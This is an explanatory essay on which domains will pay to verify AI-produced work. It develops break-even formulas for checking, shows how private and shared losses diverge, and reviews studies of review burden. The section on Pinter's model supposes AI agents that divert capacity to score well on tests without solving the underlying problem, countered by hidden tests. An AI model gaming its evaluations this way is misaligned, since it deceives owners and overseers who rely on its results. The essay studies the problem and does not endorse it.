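# Which domains will pay for verifying AI work and which will go unchecked

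## What checking AI work means and who could pay for it

AI systems now write legal briefs, clinical notes, software, financial analysis and published text faster than people can check them. Checking takes skilled people's time, which someone has to pay for. Whether anyone does depends at least as much on where the work is going as on the work itself.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft, a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One analyst checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and passes it on after six minutes. Wrong figures like these are common. In *FinVerify* (2026), a paper on verifying the output of financial AI agents, 76% of 190 errors were values that the cited source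 either did not contain or contradicted. Anyone can find such an error by opening the filing, but not by reading the draft alone.

Suppose the six-minute version, with both wrong figures still in it, goes to three places.

When a lawyer attaches AI work to a claim for damages, at least two people have a reason to open the companies' filings and check it. The lawyer's name is on the claim, and the other side pays its own lawyers to find mistakes in it.

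A finance director puts the same page before a board that is deciding whether to buy one of the three companies. No opponent will read it, but if the debt figure is wrong, the buyer overpays. The missing 28 minutes of checking cost almost nothing compared with the price of an acquisition, so someone will probably do it if anyone in the room thinks to ask.

A website runs the page as an article. The publisher earns the same advertising money whether the debt figure is right or wrong. A reader could spend half an hour checking it, but most readers would lose little from an error, and every later reader would benefit from the check without doing the work. Probably nobody checks, even if readers' combined losses exceed what the board stood to lose.

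The errors are the same each time, and so is the labour of finding them.

### The terms

*AI work* is any output that an AI system wholly or largely produces and that someone then relies on, such as a brief, a diagnosis, a code change or an article. A draft that its user throws away does not count. *Checking*, or *verification*, is the effort someone makes to find out whether a particular piece of AI work is right before anyone relies on it.

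ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, distinguishes verification from validation. It defines verification as "confirmation of truthfulness through the provision of objective evidence" and applies the term to claims about events that have already happened or results that already exist. Validation applies to claims about an intended future use and uses a weaker test, plausibility. Checking, in the everyday sense, covers both. A checker can compare last year's revenue with the filing, but can only assess whether the inputs and reasoning behind next year's forecast are sound.

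"Right" also needs a standard, and the choice of standard can matter more than any other factor. *One note in three* (2026) counted errors in the output of three AI medical scribes, programs that turn a consultation into a clinical note. The share of notes with a flagged error ranged from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. An error rate is therefore close to useless for comparing products or professions unless its standard is given. Lijo defines a defect as whatever the task's owner would send back, such as a wrong figure, a failing test or a fabricated citation. An independent auditor counts the defects in the finished work after handover, without knowing whether AI helped to make it.

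An *escaped error* is an error still in the work when someone uses it. In the example, two errors escape the second analyst and none escape the first. A caught error takes minutes to repair, but the consequences of an escaped one vary enormously. Lijo refuses to set one price for all errors, because a wrong figure in a board memo and a wrong colour on a slide cause different losses. Comparing an error's price with the cost of the checker's time gives a formal rule for when checking is worthwhile.

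The *unchecked share* is the fraction of AI work in a domain that people use without effective checking. If people in a domain use N pieces of AI work in a year, and C of those pieces had an effective check first, the unchecked share is

U = 1 − C/N.

A check is *nominal* if an approval was recorded, and *effective* if the inspection would have caught an error. Suppose that doctors sign 950 of 1,000 AI-drafted notes but read only 300 of them closely enough to notice a wrong dose. Only 5% of the notes would be recorded as unchecked, although 70% had no effective check.

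For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh studied AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, in a computational biology laboratory. They describe oversight as only nominal when a person has an approval button but cannot tell what the agent did. Effective oversight requires a person to know the system's limits, see its actions, have control over it and be able to step in before a small divergence becomes a serious failure. They add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because people grow complacent. The share of AI work that goes unchecked may well rise, then, as AI improves.

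A large unchecked share, U, need not be a disaster if the work rarely contains errors. If a fraction q of all pieces contain an error, and checkers pick pieces at random and catch every error in them, then the fraction of pieces that go into use with an error is q × U. A domain that checks a tenth of its AI work, with one faulty piece in ten thousand, is far safer than one that checks four-fifths, with one faulty piece in five. But people learn q mainly by checking, so where U is close to one, nobody may know whether q is low or high.

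### Three things that are easily taken for checking

A *system audit* examines an AI system or its maker's controls. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outside auditors to do this for the companies that build the most capable models. They define the job as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of the developers' practices against relevant standards. The auditors would look at information security, how a company uses its models internally and how it makes safety decisions. A company could pass such an audit and the debt figure on the page could still be wrong. Brundage and colleagues also warn that changes to a system can make a sound conclusion misleading within days or weeks. An audit can still help someone reading a particular page judge how suspicious to be.

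Detecting that AI wrote a text shows where it came from, not whether it is accurate. The two wrong figures would be just as wrong if a person had written them, and the same AI system also produced the correct figures around them. Detection may help an editor decide which articles to check first, but someone still has to check them.

Benchmark accuracy, the share of test questions a model gets right, comes closest to being useful here, so it misleads more people than other measures do. It is an average over many tasks, but someone using a particular page needs to know whether that page is right. Even a very high average leaves many pages with errors. If an AI system gets 99% of figures right and its errors are independent, a page of twenty figures will contain at least one error about 18% of the time.

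*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) compared how well AI tools do in a demonstration with whether they are ready for use. The study tested six document tasks from regulated finance on four models in three set-ups each, for 72 combinations. In 57 of them, the tool got everything right in a single run on a single case, which is roughly what a manager sees in a demonstration. Only 32 of those 57 also met a stricter standard. It required at least 99% accuracy across all cases and repeats and, where applicable, identical answers on repeated runs, citations that occur in the source, and stated confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones. One model scored about 93% across all the tasks but 32% on reconciling accounts, a weakness that a buyer could not have seen from the overall score alone.

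The stricter bar is one practitioner's view, and most of the test documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so the exact pass rate deserves little weight. Ahuja's main conclusion does not rely on that rate. It is that a tool's value depends less on how often it is right than on its *review burden*, the share of its output that a person must inspect to keep undetected errors under a set limit.

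### Who could pay

NIST, the US government's standards institute, lists four kinds of body that can assess whether something meets its requirements: the supplier, the purchaser, an independent third party and the government. For AI work, insurers belong on the list too, because they may have to pay for errors the others missed.

The *producer* is whoever uses AI to make the work and passes it on, such as a law firm, a software company or a publisher. The company that built the model is a supplier to the producer. A producer who checks the work saves on corrections, refunds and lawsuits, and can charge more once it is known for sound work. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI* that three economists expect firms to differ less in how well they deploy AI than in whether they can vouch for its output. But the gain depends on errors being traced back to the producer, and in the example,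 the reader who relied on a wrong debt figure never contacts the website.

The *buyer* is the client, board, patient or reader who relies on the work. Buyers have the clearest motive to pay for checking, since it protects them from their own loss, but they are often badly placed to act on it. Many hired a professional because they could not judge the work themselves, and paying for a second opinion uses up part of what the AI saved.

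An *independent checker*, such as an accounting firm or a testing laboratory, checks work for a fee paid by the producer or the buyer. It also gains a reputation that brings in more work. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a consultant who acts on the producer's behalf and under its control counts as the producer checking itself. Independence here means freedom from another's control or authority, and conflicts of interest fall under a separate term, impartiality. A checker can therefore meet the definition of independence and still fear losing the customer.

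The *state* can inspect AI work itself, through courts, regulators or public hospitals, or can order others to. It earns nothing from this but does it to protect people outside the transaction, and it is the only payer on the list with a constant reason to consider everyone's losses. Brundage and colleagues, writing about audits of AI developers, do not want to rely entirely on governments having the necessary expertise, capacity and agility. Capacity is probably a bigger problem for checking individual pieces of work, which far outnumber developers.

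An *insurer* covers losses from errors, so it pays fewer claims when someone catches errors before the work is used. It can require checking as a condition of cover or charge less to customers who check. It has no financial reason to encourage checking where losses are uninsured.

One organisation can hold several of these roles. A hospital that buys an AI scribe also produces notes, and it may insure itself.

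### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

The evaluator METR tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in a human expert's working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

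A model also fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, and whoever receives a result has to find out whether it is correct. Checking was easy in METR's original tests because METR mostly chose self-contained tasks that a computer can score, so the trend is best established for work that is cheapest to check. The models did worse where people had to judge the results. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research, and its staff found none of the evaluations good enough to use.

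Some observers think the benchmark trend overstates what AI does in real offices. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This is a serious objection to forecasts of AI working alone for months, but it matters less for checking, which also depends on the number of tasks. A few hundred fifteen-minute tasks can keep a reviewer as busy as one long task, and at an 80% success rate a fifth of them are wrong.

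The number of reviewers is not growing nearly as fast. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model this difference in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time and experience. They note that the first widely used AI products made chat replies, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can judge in seconds. Some other work is cheap to produce but too expensive to check. Using it unchecked can be rational for a firm that keeps the savings while others carry the risk. Murray writes that software reviewers cannot read everything the tools produce, and that the code often ships anyway.

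The supply of reviewers may even shrink. People become experts by doing junior work, and Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. This evidence is suggestive at best, because junior hiring today is a poor guide to the number of experts this year or next. Their larger argument also depends on AI being unable to take over the checking. They think an AI checker would share the blind spots of the system it checks, but that is still an open empirical question.

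Cost does not fully explain which work gets checked. The page of company figures takes about half an hour to check wherever it is used, which anyone could afford, but it probably still goes unchecked when it is published on the website.

### Six conditions and five domains

Several conditions must hold before any of the five possible payers will pay for checking. Software, law, medicine, finance and public information differ in which condition fails, and each is a good place to test one condition closely. The cost of checking matters in all five domains.

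| Condition | What has to be true | Where it is easiest to test |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Finding an error takes much less effort than doing the work again | All five domains |
| Visibility | Errors come to light, and soon enough to trace | Software |
| Loss | The cost of an error falls on someone who could have checked | Law |
| Inspection | A signature means that somebody looked | Medicine |
| Hiring | The checker does not lose business by reporting errors | Finance |
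| Charging | Someone can collect payment from those who benefit | Public information |

These conditions depend on one another. A heavy penalty for errors changes little if nobody discovers the errors, and a checker who isn't afraid of losing the customer is no use if nobody can afford their time.

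## When checking pays for the person who could do it

Checking an AI draft takes time now and may prevent a larger loss later. Lijo expresses this tradeoff as a formula with four quantities. The formula gives the number of minutes worth spending on a draft, and it shows how a sensible publisher can decide not to check at all, even when its readers lose hours as a result.

### The break-even rule

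As before, q is the error rate, the share of drafts that contain an error. κ (kappa) is the average number of minutes a checker needs to find an existing error. R is the work of repairing an error once the checker has found it, and c is the loss from an error that escapes. Both are measured in minutes of work, so they share a unit with κ. The formula assumes that c is larger than R, since otherwise nobody would bother to repair anything.

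Lijo treats checking as a search and borrows the mathematics from B. O. Koopman, who wrote a theory of search for the US Navy in the 1940s. Someone who looks steadily, with no idea where the error is, has a chance e^(−V/κ) of still not having found it after V minutes. With κ at 5 minutes, a checker finds 63% of errors within five minutes, 86% within ten and 95% within fifteen. The expected cost of a draft that gets V minutes of checking is then

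J(V) = V + q × [R × (1 − e^(−V/κ)) + c × e^(−V/κ)].

The first term is the time spent checking. The bracket is the loss if there is an error, which is R if the checker finds it and c if the checker misses it.

One more minute of checking costs one minute. What it saves depends on the chance that an error is still hidden in the draft, q × e^(−V/κ), the chance of finding it in that minute, about 1/κ, and the saving from finding it, c − R. Checking is worth continuing while the product of the three is more than one. At the very start V is zero, so the first minute pays only if q × (c − R)/κ is above one. The *break-even error rate* is therefore

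q₀ = κ/(c − R).

Below q₀, checking costs more than it saves. Above it, the best checking time is the one at which the saving from another minute has fallen to exactly one minute:

V* = κ × ln(q/q₀).

If κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, an escaped error takes ten hours to clear up, and the break-even rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 5% of drafts contain an error, the checker should spend about 9 minutes on each draft. The expected time per draft is about 14 minutes, with 8.9 minutes for checking, 0.4 for repairs and 5.1 for errors that still escape. Without checking, the expected time would be 30 minutes per draft (5% of 600).

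### A better model makes work faster before it makes it cleaner

The checker in this example stops when the chance that an error remains falls to 0.85%, whatever the chance was at the start. The checker spends about 16 minutes on each draft when the error rate is 20%, about 9 minutes when it is 5%, and less than one minute when it is 1%. In all three cases, 0.85% of the finished drafts contain an error.

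So if a firm that checks sensibly switches to a much more accurate AI system, it will save time, but its clients will see no fewer mistakes. Quality starts to improve only when the error rate drops below 0.85%. At that point the firm stops checking, and all the system's errors reach clients.

Checking time falls with the logarithm of the error rate, so each tenfold drop in the rate saves 11.5 minutes per draft, as long as the rate stays above break-even. Where errors are very expensive, going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy saves as much checking time as going from 90% to 99%, although the step to 99.9% looks far smaller on a leaderboard.

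A lower κ does make checked work cleaner. If better sourcing halves the time needed to find an error, it also halves q₀ and the number of escaped errors. Lijo lists these predictions about people as untested. They follow from the formula only for a checker who knows the error rate and acts on it.

Before a firm can stop checking, it has to check enough drafts to establish that the error rate is below q₀. After k drafts in a row without an error, it can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is no higher than 1 − 0.05^(1/k). Lowering that bound to q₀ takes roughly 3/q₀ error-free drafts. In the example, the firm would need 352 drafts of the same kind, all thoroughly checked, which would take 88 hours at fifteen minutes each.

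A system can also fail this test even when its error rate is low enough to justify stopping the checks. With a true error rate of 0.4%, less than half the break-even rate, it has only about a one in four chance of getting through 352 drafts without an error. If an escaped error loses the firm a hundred times as much time, 60,000 minutes, the firm needs about 36,000 clean drafts. Few firms produce that many drafts of one kind before they change the system that writes them, so counting clean drafts will rarely justify stopping the checks when the stakes are very high.

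### Private loss and total loss

The *total loss* from an error is the combined loss to everyone it affects. The *private loss* is the part that falls on whoever could have checked. In the calculation so far, both were 600 minutes.

Now suppose the drafts are articles on a website. An error still takes up 600 minutes in total, but readers lose 570 of them and the publisher loses 30, perhaps to a correction and a few angry emails. The publisher's break-even error rate is 5/(30 − 10), or 25%. Only 5% of its articles contain errors, so it doesn't check them.

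Skipping the check is clearly the right choice for the publisher. It can expect to spend 1.5 minutes on an unchecked article, and nine minutes of checking would raise that to about 9.5. But the publisher and its readers together lose 30 minutes per unchecked article, compared with about 14 if it were checked. Skipping the check saves the publisher 8 minutes but takes an extra 24 from its readers.

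The publisher's share of the loss matters a lot over part of its range and hardly at all elsewhere. The table applies Lijo's formula to the same articles, with q at 5%, and varies only the publisher's own loss. In the top row, that loss is the full 600 minutes plus a fine.

| Publisher's loss from an escaped error (minutes) | Break-even rate | Checking per article (minutes) | Articles published with an error | Expected cost to everyone per article (minutes) |
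|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 0.42% | 12.4 | 0.42% | 15.4 |
| 600 | 0.85% | 8.9 | 0.85% | 14.4 |
| 300 | 1.7% | 5.3 | 1.7% | 16.0 |
| 150 | 3.6% | 1.7 | 3.6% | 23.3 |
| 110 | 5% | 0 | 5% | 30.0 |
| 30 | 25% | 0 | 5% | 30.0 |

A publisher that bears half the loss checks enough to achieve about 90% of the possible saving. One that bears less than 110 minutes, or 18%, of the loss does no checking, so raising its share from 5% to 15% would change nothing. A penalty for errors therefore has to exceed this threshold, but it does not have to match the harm closely. Setting it at twice the harm wastes only about a minute per article.

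The same split can occur inside one organisation. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who decides whether to hand a task to AI and how hard to check the result. The employee weighs their effort against their own gain from success and loss from failure, which differ from the employer's. In the paper's illustration, success is worth 8 to the employee and 14 to the employer, and failure means a loss of 6 for the employee and 12 for the employer.

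Employees who are poor at spotting AI errors may then delegate more and check less than the employer would like, and the employer can end up worse off than before it had AI. This happens in the model even though nobody is lazy, biased or misinformed. Huang and colleagues also find that the change is abrupt, so that of two employees with almost the same skill at checking, one may do the task by hand while the other delegates it. A better AI system can leave the employer worse off by leading more employees to delegate. So although the board in the earlier example has every reason to want its debt figure checked, the analyst who prepares the page may not.

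### The economy-wide version

Lijo's rule covers one draft and one checker. Catalini and colleagues apply similar reasoning to all the tasks in an economy, and give each task two costs.

The cost of automating a task is the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and knowledge, both public and proprietary. The cost of verifying the result is

c_H = w × t/S,

where t is the *feedback delay*, the time between using a piece of work and learning whether it was right, S is the checker's experience and w is the wage that such experience commands.

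Catalini and colleagues include the feedback delay in their formula for the cost of checking because whoever approves a piece of work stays answerable for it until the outcome is known, and will want to be paid for that. Reading an investment memo takes the same hour whether the truth comes out next week or in eight years, but the longer wait makes the check more expensive. An expert can judge sooner how things will turn out, which lowers the cost, but also charges more. If wages rise faster than experience, hiring a better expert makes the check more expensive overall.

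A firm automates a task when AI costs less than a person's wage. It verifies the result when doing so costs less than its *verification budget*, B, which is the most it would pay for the check. These two comparisons sort all work into four zones.

| | Verification costs less than the budget | Verification costs more than the budget |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the task more cheaply | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
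| A person does the task more cheaply | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The runaway risk zone is where firms use work unchecked. It includes the website's articles, not just the exotic or very difficult tasks its name suggests. Under Lijo's rule, checking a draft is worthwhile when q × (c − R) is larger than κ, so q × (c − R) is the most time worth spending on the check. That limit is one minute for the publisher (5% of 20) and about 30 minutes for everyone together (5% of 590). Finding an error takes five minutes on average, which is far too long for the publisher but well worth it for everyone together.

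Catalini and colleagues then prove that firms check too little whenever they bear only part of the loss. In the proof a large number of firms each choose an amount of effort v to put into verification. The cost of that effort, k(v), rises more and more steeply. Effort by any firm makes verification easier for all of them, since it produces tools, precedents and shared knowledge about what goes wrong. Each firm bears a fraction θ of the total loss and raises its effort until

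k′(v) = θ × (the loss that one more unit of effort prevents).

The left side is the cost of a little more effort. A planner who cared about everyone's losses would use θ = 1. Because k′(v) rises with v, the two sides are equal at a lower level of effort for any smaller θ, and checking falls to zero as θ does.

The argument is sound, but assuming that firms bear only a fraction of the harm is already close to concluding that they will spend too little to prevent it. The problem may be even worse than the proof implies. With thousands of firms, one firm's effort barely changes the common stock of tools and precedents, so a self-interested firm would ignore the benefit of adding to that stock, whatever its θ. Catalini and colleagues leave the full formal treatment of this part to a later version of the paper.

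Their budget is more useful than their proof for telling domains apart, because the budget can change. In the model, a firm's best budget rises with its liability for unverified failures and with the number of AI agents it runs, and falls as the agents get better at doing what people intended. A law that raises liability can therefore move work out of the runaway risk zone without making checking cheaper.

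### A model in which owners may check too much

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) reaches a less one-sided answer. In its model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to tasks that earn them a good score but are useless to the owner, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, they also raise the probability of a loss that hits every firm and worker. Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, which makes diverting capacity less attractive to the agents.

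Owners in this model do "not necessarily buy too little" verification. An owner who pays for it expects more useful work from the agents at today's wages. But when all owners pay for it, useful AI work expands, firms want more workers to go with it, and wages rise because the number of workers is fixed. The higher wages are a transfer from firms to workers rather than a loss, but they make useful AI work less profitable, which pushes the agents back towards the useless task. The owners therefore get less for their money than each expected. If there were no common loss, everyone would be better off with slightly less verification.

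The possibility of a common loss pushes the other way, toward too little verification, because more verification makes the loss less likely and no single owner counts that benefit to others. Whether owners verify too much or too little on balance depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either. Pinter took rough parameter values for the main model from four language models, not from data on firms.

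Pinter disagrees with Catalini and colleagues mostly because their models differ on who loses when an agent does bad work. In Pinter's model, the wasted capacity belongs to the owner, who bears all of the lost profit, and outsiders suffer only through the common loss. Catalini and colleagues assume that the firm bears only a fraction of the harm from unverified work and that one firm's verification directly helps others. Their core model also takes wages as given, so the effect that can make owners overspend does not arise.

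For most AI work that people outside the firm rely on, it is more realistic to assume that the firm bears only part of the loss from an error. When a reader acts on a wrong debt figure, the publisher doesn't bear the reader's loss, and the error isn't a catastrophe for the whole economy, so Pinter's model doesn't include the harm. The wage effect also seems to have little bearing on whether to spend nine minutes checking an article. The model fits better where a company's agents waste the company's own resources, and in those cases a general claim that markets supply too little checking would be too strong.

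One of Pinter's results is compatible with both views. Moving a little money from AI capacity to verification, compared with what owners choose by themselves, makes people better off, even in cases where adding verification without cutting capacity would not. The shift lowers the risk of a common loss without giving up useful production. Firms splitting a fixed AI budget are probably spending too much of it on capacity.

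### What happens when the assumptions fail

The break-even rule assumes that the checker knows the error rate. Usually the checker has only an impression of it, formed on other tasks or taken from a vendor. Lijo calculates how much time a wrong impression wastes. In the example, someone who thinks the system errs ten times less often than it does will put the rate at 0.5%, skip the check and lose about 16 minutes per draft. Someone who thinks it errs ten times more often than it does will check for 20 minutes and lose only 7. Too much suspicion wastes less time than too much trust, but it slows the work immediately, while the losses from too much trust come later and often fall on someone else.

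κ can be even harder to learn than q. Ahuja observes that every pilot project reports accuracy, while almost none report whether anyone could detect the errors. A firm may know that its tool is right 95% of the time and have no idea whether finding the other 5% takes two minutes or two hours.

Firms can learn these numbers as they go. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes an algorithm for dividing a fixed budget of human checks among many tasks when the AI's reliability on each task is still unknown. It uses the results of early checks to direct later ones to the tasks where checking is most needed. This helps an organisation that has already decided to pay for some checking, but does little for the publisher, whose budget is close to zero.

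An error rate for each draft would be much more useful than an average. Suppose the 5% average comes from one draft in ten with a 41% chance of an error and nine with a 1% chance. A checker who could tell them apart would spend about 19 minutes on the risky one and under a minute on each of the others. The average checking time would fall from 9 minutes to less than 3, and no more errors would escape. AI systems can supply some of this information by reporting how confident they are. In one task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a policy that chose between the AI's answer and the person's according to the AI's confidence had the highest accuracy. But the researchers calculated that result from answers people had already given and did not test the policy on new participants. They also warn that a model may be confidently wrong, and a checker guided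 by confidence will miss those errors.

The formula assumes at most one error per draft, which is false for the page with two wrong figures. If errors occur independently, and each adds its own cost and takes its own time to find, the formula still holds with q replaced by the expected number of errors. But real errors often come in clusters. A system that took one figure from the wrong year has probably taken others from it too, so a checker who finds one error has reason to keep looking after fixing it.

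Lijo also tests what happens if the checker does stop at the first error. The share of drafts with an escaped error then rises slightly as the system improves, instead of staying constant. It is 0.60% when the system errs 30% of the time, 0.77% at 10% and 0.84% at 2%. If errors turn up mostly early or mostly late in the search, the logarithmic formula fails. But for every pattern of search, a checker who trusts the system more will never check longer or let fewer errors escape. There is therefore good reason to trust the direction of the effects, but little reason to trust the exact minutes in the example.

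Like the rational checker in these models, people respond to costs and stakes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which changing the costs and benefits of checking changed how often people accepted wrong AI answers. In the experiments for *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with money at stake asked for AI advice less often, relied on it less and gave more accurate answers.

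The response is incomplete, however. Even with money at stake, those participants were less willing to admit that they did not know than people who had no AI to ask. In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), only 38.9% of respondents said that a high-stakes subject prompted them to double-check a chatbot's answer, and people did not check consistently or systematically. The rational model therefore probably overstates how much people check. Its forecast is safe when the formula gives zero minutes, as it does for the publisher, but when the formula gives nine, people may well spend less.

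### When leaving work unchecked is efficient

If the system in the example made errors in only 0.2% of drafts, people using a thousand drafts unchecked would lose about 20 hours to undetected errors. Giving each draft the nine-minute check would take about 152 hours, nearly all of it spent confirming that correct drafts were correct. The checkers could have spent that time on worse drafts or on other work. A hospital or court that insisted on fully checking everything would make patients or litigants wait for no good reason.

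Factories have long used similar reasoning. A standard rule in quality control is to divide the cost of inspecting a part by the cost of letting a bad one through, then inspect every incoming part if the defect rate is above that ratio and none if it is below.

Catalini and colleagues largely leave out this case, because their production formula counts only work that people can afford to verify as useful output and treats the rest as waste or risk. A correct translation that nobody checked would add nothing, even if its reader understood it. Their estimate of the damage from unverified work is therefore too pessimistic wherever AI is already very reliable.

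Checking is worthwhile overall when q is above the break-even rate for the *total* loss. In the website example that rate is 0.85%, while the publisher's own break-even rate is 25%. Below 0.85%, checking isn't worthwhile and nobody will do it. Above 25%, the publisher checks for its own sake. Between the two rates, the publisher doesn't check even though checking would be worthwhile for everyone together, and this is where the waste occurs.

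The time lost by not checking also shrinks quickly as AI improves. At an error rate of 24%, just low enough for the publisher to stop checking, people lose about 120 minutes per article in total. At 5% they lose 16 minutes, and at 2% only two and a half. A firm that checks carefully uses a better model to save time, while a publisher that never checks passes the whole improvement on to its readers as fewer errors. Better models may do more for the reader of an unchecked website than for the client of a careful law firm, which is a strong reason not to treat every rise in the unchecked share as bad news.

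The break-even calculation assumes that every error has the same cost, c. But a system that is right 99.5% of the time may fail mainly on unusual cases, and those can be the expensive ones. The calculation also treats errors as separate events. Thousands of firms that use the same system may make the same mistake in the same week, and the combined loss can be much larger than if the mistakes had happened separately. Both effects would lower the true break-even rate, possibly by a lot.

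The other is that someone has to know the error rate. The factory rule applies only if the manufacturer monitors the production process continuously, so that it notices when the defect rate rises. For AI work, the equivalent is to check a random sample for as long as the work goes on. This need not take much time, since a fifteen-minute check of one article in fifty averages 18 seconds per article.

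The publisher has little reason to pay even that. Once it has checked eleven articles and found no errors, it can be confident that its error rate is below 25%, and nothing more it could learn would change its decision. It would do the same whether the true rate were 5%, at which its readers lose half an hour per article, or 0.5%, at which leaving the articles unchecked is best for everyone.

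## What checking costs and why tasks differ

The examples so far assumed that finding an error takes five minutes, but in real work it can take seconds, or longer than redoing the whole job by hand. This time is separate from the error rate. Suppose two tools each produce a page of fifty figures without sources, and one gets all fifty right while the other gets five wrong. Anyone who wants to be sure of either page has to look up all fifty figures.

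It helps to measure checking against the work it replaces. Let H be the time a person needs to do a task by hand, and let r, the *checking ratio*, be the time needed to check the AI's version divided by H. The careful analyst in the opening example spent 28 minutes more than the careless one on a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand, so r was about 31%, including the corrections. If b is the review burden, the share of output that a person must inspect, then reviewing takes about b × r × H, and AI can speed up the work by a factor of at most

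1/(b × r).

When r is 31% and a person reviews everything, the limit is about 3.2, even if the AI is instant and never wrong. A more accurate model raises the limit only if it lets people review less of the output or review it faster.

### Where the time goes

Checkers spend part of their time looking for the passage that would settle the question. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied a job that requires a lot of this searching. When a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, the Superior Court of Los Angeles County can rule for the company claiming the money, but its staff should first confirm that the filing meets more than a dozen legal requirements. A case runs to about 55 pages, and court attorneys spend around four minutes on it. Trained law students who applied written guidelines took 14 minutes. Of 188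 cases that the court had approved, 4% had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment altogether.

The researchers then had 66 law students review cases with and without help from an AI system, which gave a finding on each requirement and highlighted the supporting passages in the filing. The aided reviews were 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate. The gains were largest for requirements that called for a long search, but even there the time fell by at most 34%. Citations make checking faster, but the students still spent most of the time reading and deciding.

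Someone who knows the subject has to spend that remaining time, and may need some of it to find out what the AI was supposed to do. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 code reviewers to rank eight activities by the time they take, once for changes written by people and once for changes written by AI. For AI-written changes, writing feedback dropped 0.81 places on average, while coordinating with others, including the person who prompted the AI, rose 0.38 places. This suggests that a reviewer can't treat an AI-written change like a colleague's, but the reviewers ranked the activities rather than timing them, so the survey doesn't show whether reviewing AI code takes longer overall.

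Catalini and colleagues also count feedback delay as a cost. The delay ranges from milliseconds for a compiler that reports a faulty line of code to years for a venture capital investment. They treat any check that a machine can run, such as a software test, as part of production, because it no longer uses an expert's time. They use "verification" only for the checking that remains, so its cost can rise even as machine checks improve.

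### An accurate tool that needs full review

Ahuja's study of financial document tasks is the most direct measurement of review burden. It covered 72 combinations of task, model and set-up, each run three times, which produced 5,093 separately scored answers. In the plain set-up, the AI only did the task. In the second, it also had to cite a passage for each answer, state its confidence and decline to answer where the document gave no support. The third added a pass in which the AI reread its answers against the source and corrected them.

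As the first section reported, 25 of the 57 combinations that passed a demonstration failed to meet the production standard. Inaccuracy contributed to 22 of these failures but was the only problem in two. In 15 cases the stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. Three combinations failed only because the same input produced different answers on different runs, which a demonstration that runs once can't show.

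To measure the burden of checking, Ahuja assumed a reviewer who starts with the least confident answers and stops at a cut-off. Ahuja set the cut-off on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, with a limit of 1% on the errors left after review.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Response time | Output a person must review | Combinations that stayed within the error limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 9.7 seconds | 100% | 20 of 20 |
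| Citations and confidence | 94.8% | 11.9 seconds | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| Citations, confidence and a self-check | 94.8% | 22.1 seconds | 44% | 16 of 20 |

The plain tool was the most accurate but needed the most review. It gave no confidence levels, so the reviewer couldn't tell which answers to skip. Inspecting about 38% of its output could have been enough to meet the limit, but only if the reviewer had chosen those answers with hindsight.

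The 100% figure depends partly on the method, which lets the reviewer sort answers only by stated confidence, while a firm could also sort them by task. The plain tool never got a field wrong when it extracted terms from fund documents, so a firm that kept records of errors by task could reasonably check only a sample of those extractions and spend its time on other tasks.

The 49% figure also warrants caution. The self-checking set-up broke the error limit in four combinations out of 20 and the set-up with citations and confidence broke it in three, although Ahuja describes self-checking as the only one to break it. The difference could easily be chance. In both set-ups, halving the review sometimes let through more errors than the firm had agreed to accept.

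Stated confidence was also a weak guide to which answers were right. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, a useless confidence score ranks the right one higher half the time. The scores in the second set-up did so 63% of the time on average, below the 70% that the production standard requires. On summaries of real filings the average was 52%, so a reviewer who relied on confidence there would have done little better than chance.

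Like the pass rates, these figures depend on one practitioner's thresholds and mostly synthetic documents. The study counted answers but did not time reviewers. Halving the number of answers to inspect may save less than half the time, since the doubtful answers that remain probably take longest.

### Extracting a field and reconciling an account

In the extraction task, the AI had to fill in twelve fields, such as a fund's fees, from an offering document. Every model got every field right in every set-up. In the reconciliation task, it received an opening balance, a closing balance and 15 to 24 transactions, and had to report whether they agreed and, if not, by how much. Average accuracy was 79.9%.

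Most of that gap comes from the one model that scored 32%. The other three scored between 92% and 99%, averaging about 96%. The weak model did no better than chance at judging whether the accounts agreed, and it gave the right amount even less often. The results therefore don't show that AI in general is bad at reconciling accounts.

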